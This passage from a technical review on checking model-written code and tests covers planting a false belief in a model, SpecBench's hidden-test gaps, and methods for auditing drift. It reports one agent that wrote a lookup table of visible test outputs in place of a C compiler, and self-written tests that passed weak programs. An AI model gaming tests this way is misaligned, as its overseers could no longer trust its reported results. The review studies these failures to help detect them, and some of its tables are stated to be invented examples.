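Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested whether training would remove a misreading they had planted in a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base until it usually took "at most n" to mean "less than n", then trained it on tasks it wrote itself. For each task, the model wrote a one-sentence specification, a program that implemented it, and an example call. It then tried eight times to predict the output from the specification and the call alone. An answer key, which plays the same part as a test's expected output, determined which predictions were right. The model trained on the correct predictions from tasks where it was right in one to seven of the eight attempts.

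In one arm, the key came from running the model's own program. In another, the model as it was before the planting wrote a second program from the same specification, and that program supplied the key. A control arm had no tasks on this topic. The table gives the share of correct answers after three rounds, on questions where the misreading gives a wrong answer:

| Planting | Before training | Own program as key | No tasks on the topic | Original model's program as key |
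|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first seed | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong, second seed | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak, first seed | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak, second seed | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design almost guaranteed that the model's own programs would fail as a key. In the first round after strong planting, the program contained the misreading in all 431 tasks they could check, and running a program can't correct a mistake about what it was supposed to do. They describe this arm as a training-time version of the effect that Konstantinou and colleagues measured. The successful key came from a model known to be free of the planted error, which a developer would not normally have. Even that model miscounted positions in 5% to 34% of the tasks on a second topic, "the k-th smallest" number.

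Training with a correct key also sometimes failed to remove a misreading. The second planted misreading was to count positions from zero, and the model did this in at least 99% of its answers. Hardly any predictions matched the correct key, so the training filter discarded nearly all of these tasks. After six rounds in one run, the model still gave the misread answer 96% of the time. GRPO has the same limitation when every program in a group fails. A policy that always misreads a phrase can therefore keep doing so even when the reference tests are perfect. Both arms of a comparison would then share the error, so the gap between them would not reveal it.

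Training with the correct key also introduced a new error. The number n was in the list in all but 4 of the 10,924 tasks about "at most n". As the model learned to count n, it also began to count the next larger number when n was absent, so it might count 17 among the prices "at most 16". A benchmark with n in every list would have shown the improvement in counting n but not this error. After three rounds, 18% to 38% of the model's answers about lists without n were too high, compared with 1% to 7% before training. In the six-round run, accuracy on lists containing n reached 88%, while on lists without n it fell from 37 to 23 correct out of 50.

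Testing cases close to a corrected error, where the old mistake happened to give the right answer, is therefore worthwhile. Chauhan and colleagues used one small model, planted the misreadings deliberately, and trained the model to imitate its own correct answers instead of using GRPO. Their results show how a shared error can survive training, but not how common such errors are.

### Larger programs

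Most published comparisons of test sources use short programs, whose parts have little opportunity to interact. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied programs ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. In each of 30 tasks, an agent could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test used both in one query.

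Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. (The abstract gives 28 points and doesn't mention the percentile.) Program size predicts the gap only weakly, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

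One agent asked to write a C compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible tests' expected outputs. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because its visible score was higher.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Deliberate exploits were rare, and combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an agent that makes an honest attempt can also have a large gap. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler. SpecBench doesn't measure drift during reinforcement learning, because the agents revised their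 programs against the tests while the model's weights stayed fixed. Its results still give reason to doubt that a small gap on short programs will stay small on large ones.

A respected test suite can miss a whole category of behaviour, as another case in the paper shows. Claude's C Compiler, which a Claude model wrote under human supervision, passes every test in a standard GCC suite of more than 900 programs. It scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The GCC suite contains only valid programs, so adding more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

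### Scoring each policy on three sets of tests

The scores in the next two tables are invented. "Own tests" is the share of training problems that a policy solves according to the tests that rewarded it, and "held-out tests" is its benchmark score:

| Arm | Own tests, start to end | Held-out tests, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | 40% to 75% | 38% to 48% |
| Reference tests | 40% to 62% | 38% to 52% |

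The generated-test arm finishes 4 points behind the reference arm on the benchmark, with a recovered share of 71%. But its score on its own tests is 27 points above its held-out score, up from 2 points at the start. In the reference arm, the same gap grew from 2 points to 10. The wider gap in the generated-test arm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish drift, because the own-test and held-out scores come from different problems and the policy may have memorised solutions to the training problems.

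To remove that difference, the experimenter can run each policy's programs for the same training problems on the generated tests, the reference tests and a third, independent set. The experimenter also compares the programs with a trusted solution on many random inputs. These are four possible outcomes for the policy trained on generated tests:

| Likely explanation | Generated tests | Reference tests | Third set | Matches trusted solution |
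|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards errors that the generated tests accept | 75% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Reference tests that reject correct programs | 75% | 50% | 73% | 72% |
| Three weak sets of tests | 75% | 73% | 74% | 50% |
| Learning that doesn't carry over to new problems | 75% | 74% | 73% | 72% |

Without the last column, the second outcome would be ambiguous, because the third set might contain the same misreading as the generated tests. The reference arm's policy needs the same check. If it passes the reference tests on 62% of the problems but matches the trusted solution on only 50%, it has probably drifted too.

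Measuring drift requires the starting policy's scores as a baseline, since errors it already made are not drift. In Zhang's comparison of small and large test suites, false acceptances reached their long-run level within the first few steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Training rewarded these existing errors, but there was no sign that it made them more common.

To check whether the benchmark is weak, the experimenter repeats the comparison with a trusted solution on the benchmark's problems. If the policies match it on 36% and 50% of those problems, the true gap is closer to 14 points than to 4, and the benchmark missed most of it. If they match it on 57% each, the benchmark's tests are too strict and reject more correct programs from the generated-test arm than from the other arm.

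Scores on an arm's own tests can't replace the third set. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had models repeatedly rewrite both a game-playing program and its tests. GPT-5.5's final programs averaged 7.4 points in the game Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5, but their own tests gave them a perfect score. The paper also proves a limit on any rule that uses only the agent's own evidence to accept or reject an update. If α is the probability of rejecting a sound update and β the probability of accepting a harmful one, then

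α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two kinds of update in the probability of any observable result. If TV is 0.1, at least one of the two error rates must be 45% or more.

The third set should come from a different kind of source, such as official contest tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests miss bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written programs, so several model-written sets may omit the same kinds of input. Scoring on three sets can't find an error if the program passes all three.

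### Comparing programs with a trusted solution

Random inputs can expose errors that none of the test writers thought of, but only if the errors aren't too rare. A bug that affects one input in 1,000 has a 90% chance of going undetected with 100 random inputs and a 5% chance with 3,000. The range of the inputs also matters. Short lists of numbers between −100 and 100 would almost never trigger the threeSum bug, while lists of ten numbers between −3 and 3 often would. Mixing small ranges, repeated values and extreme sizes with ordinary random inputs is therefore better than just generating more ordinary ones.

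A program can be correct even when its output differs from the trusted solution's, because the problem may allow several answers or the input may violate the problem's constraints. The trusted solution may also contain an error, and comparing outputs will not reveal it if the policy's program has the same error. A second solution, written by someone who has not seen the first, reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

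### Inspecting the programs

When the sets of tests disagree about a program, a reviewer who does not know which arm produced it should decide which set is right. The audit method used by Zhang, Xu and colleagues is a good model because it requires evidence that anyone can run. The reviewer must produce a correct program that fails a test to call that test too strict, and a valid input for which the output contradicts the problem statement to call a program wrong.

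Many solutions can share a bug, so the verdict with more support may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* describes how to clean a generated suite by removing tests, starting with those that reject the most solutions labelled correct. If the suite needs only a few removals, those tests were probably invalid. If it needs many, either most of the generated tests are wrong or the tests have exposed a bug common to many of the "correct" solutions, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

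The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Sion and April initially counted 323 of their verifiers' tests as invalid, but 282 of them had failed because the system called test functions without their arguments. A reviewer should therefore check that the reference solution passes a disputed test before blaming the policy's program.

The reviewer should also read a random sample of the programs that passed everything, since this group includes any program with an error that all the tests miss. If the reviewer finds no errors in 100 of these programs, the error rate in the group could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the reviewer recognises every error, which is doubtful when the problem statement is ambiguous. Two people could identify some of the ambiguous problems by each writing down what the program should do on a few awkward inputs, before seeing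 any code or tests, and then comparing their answers.
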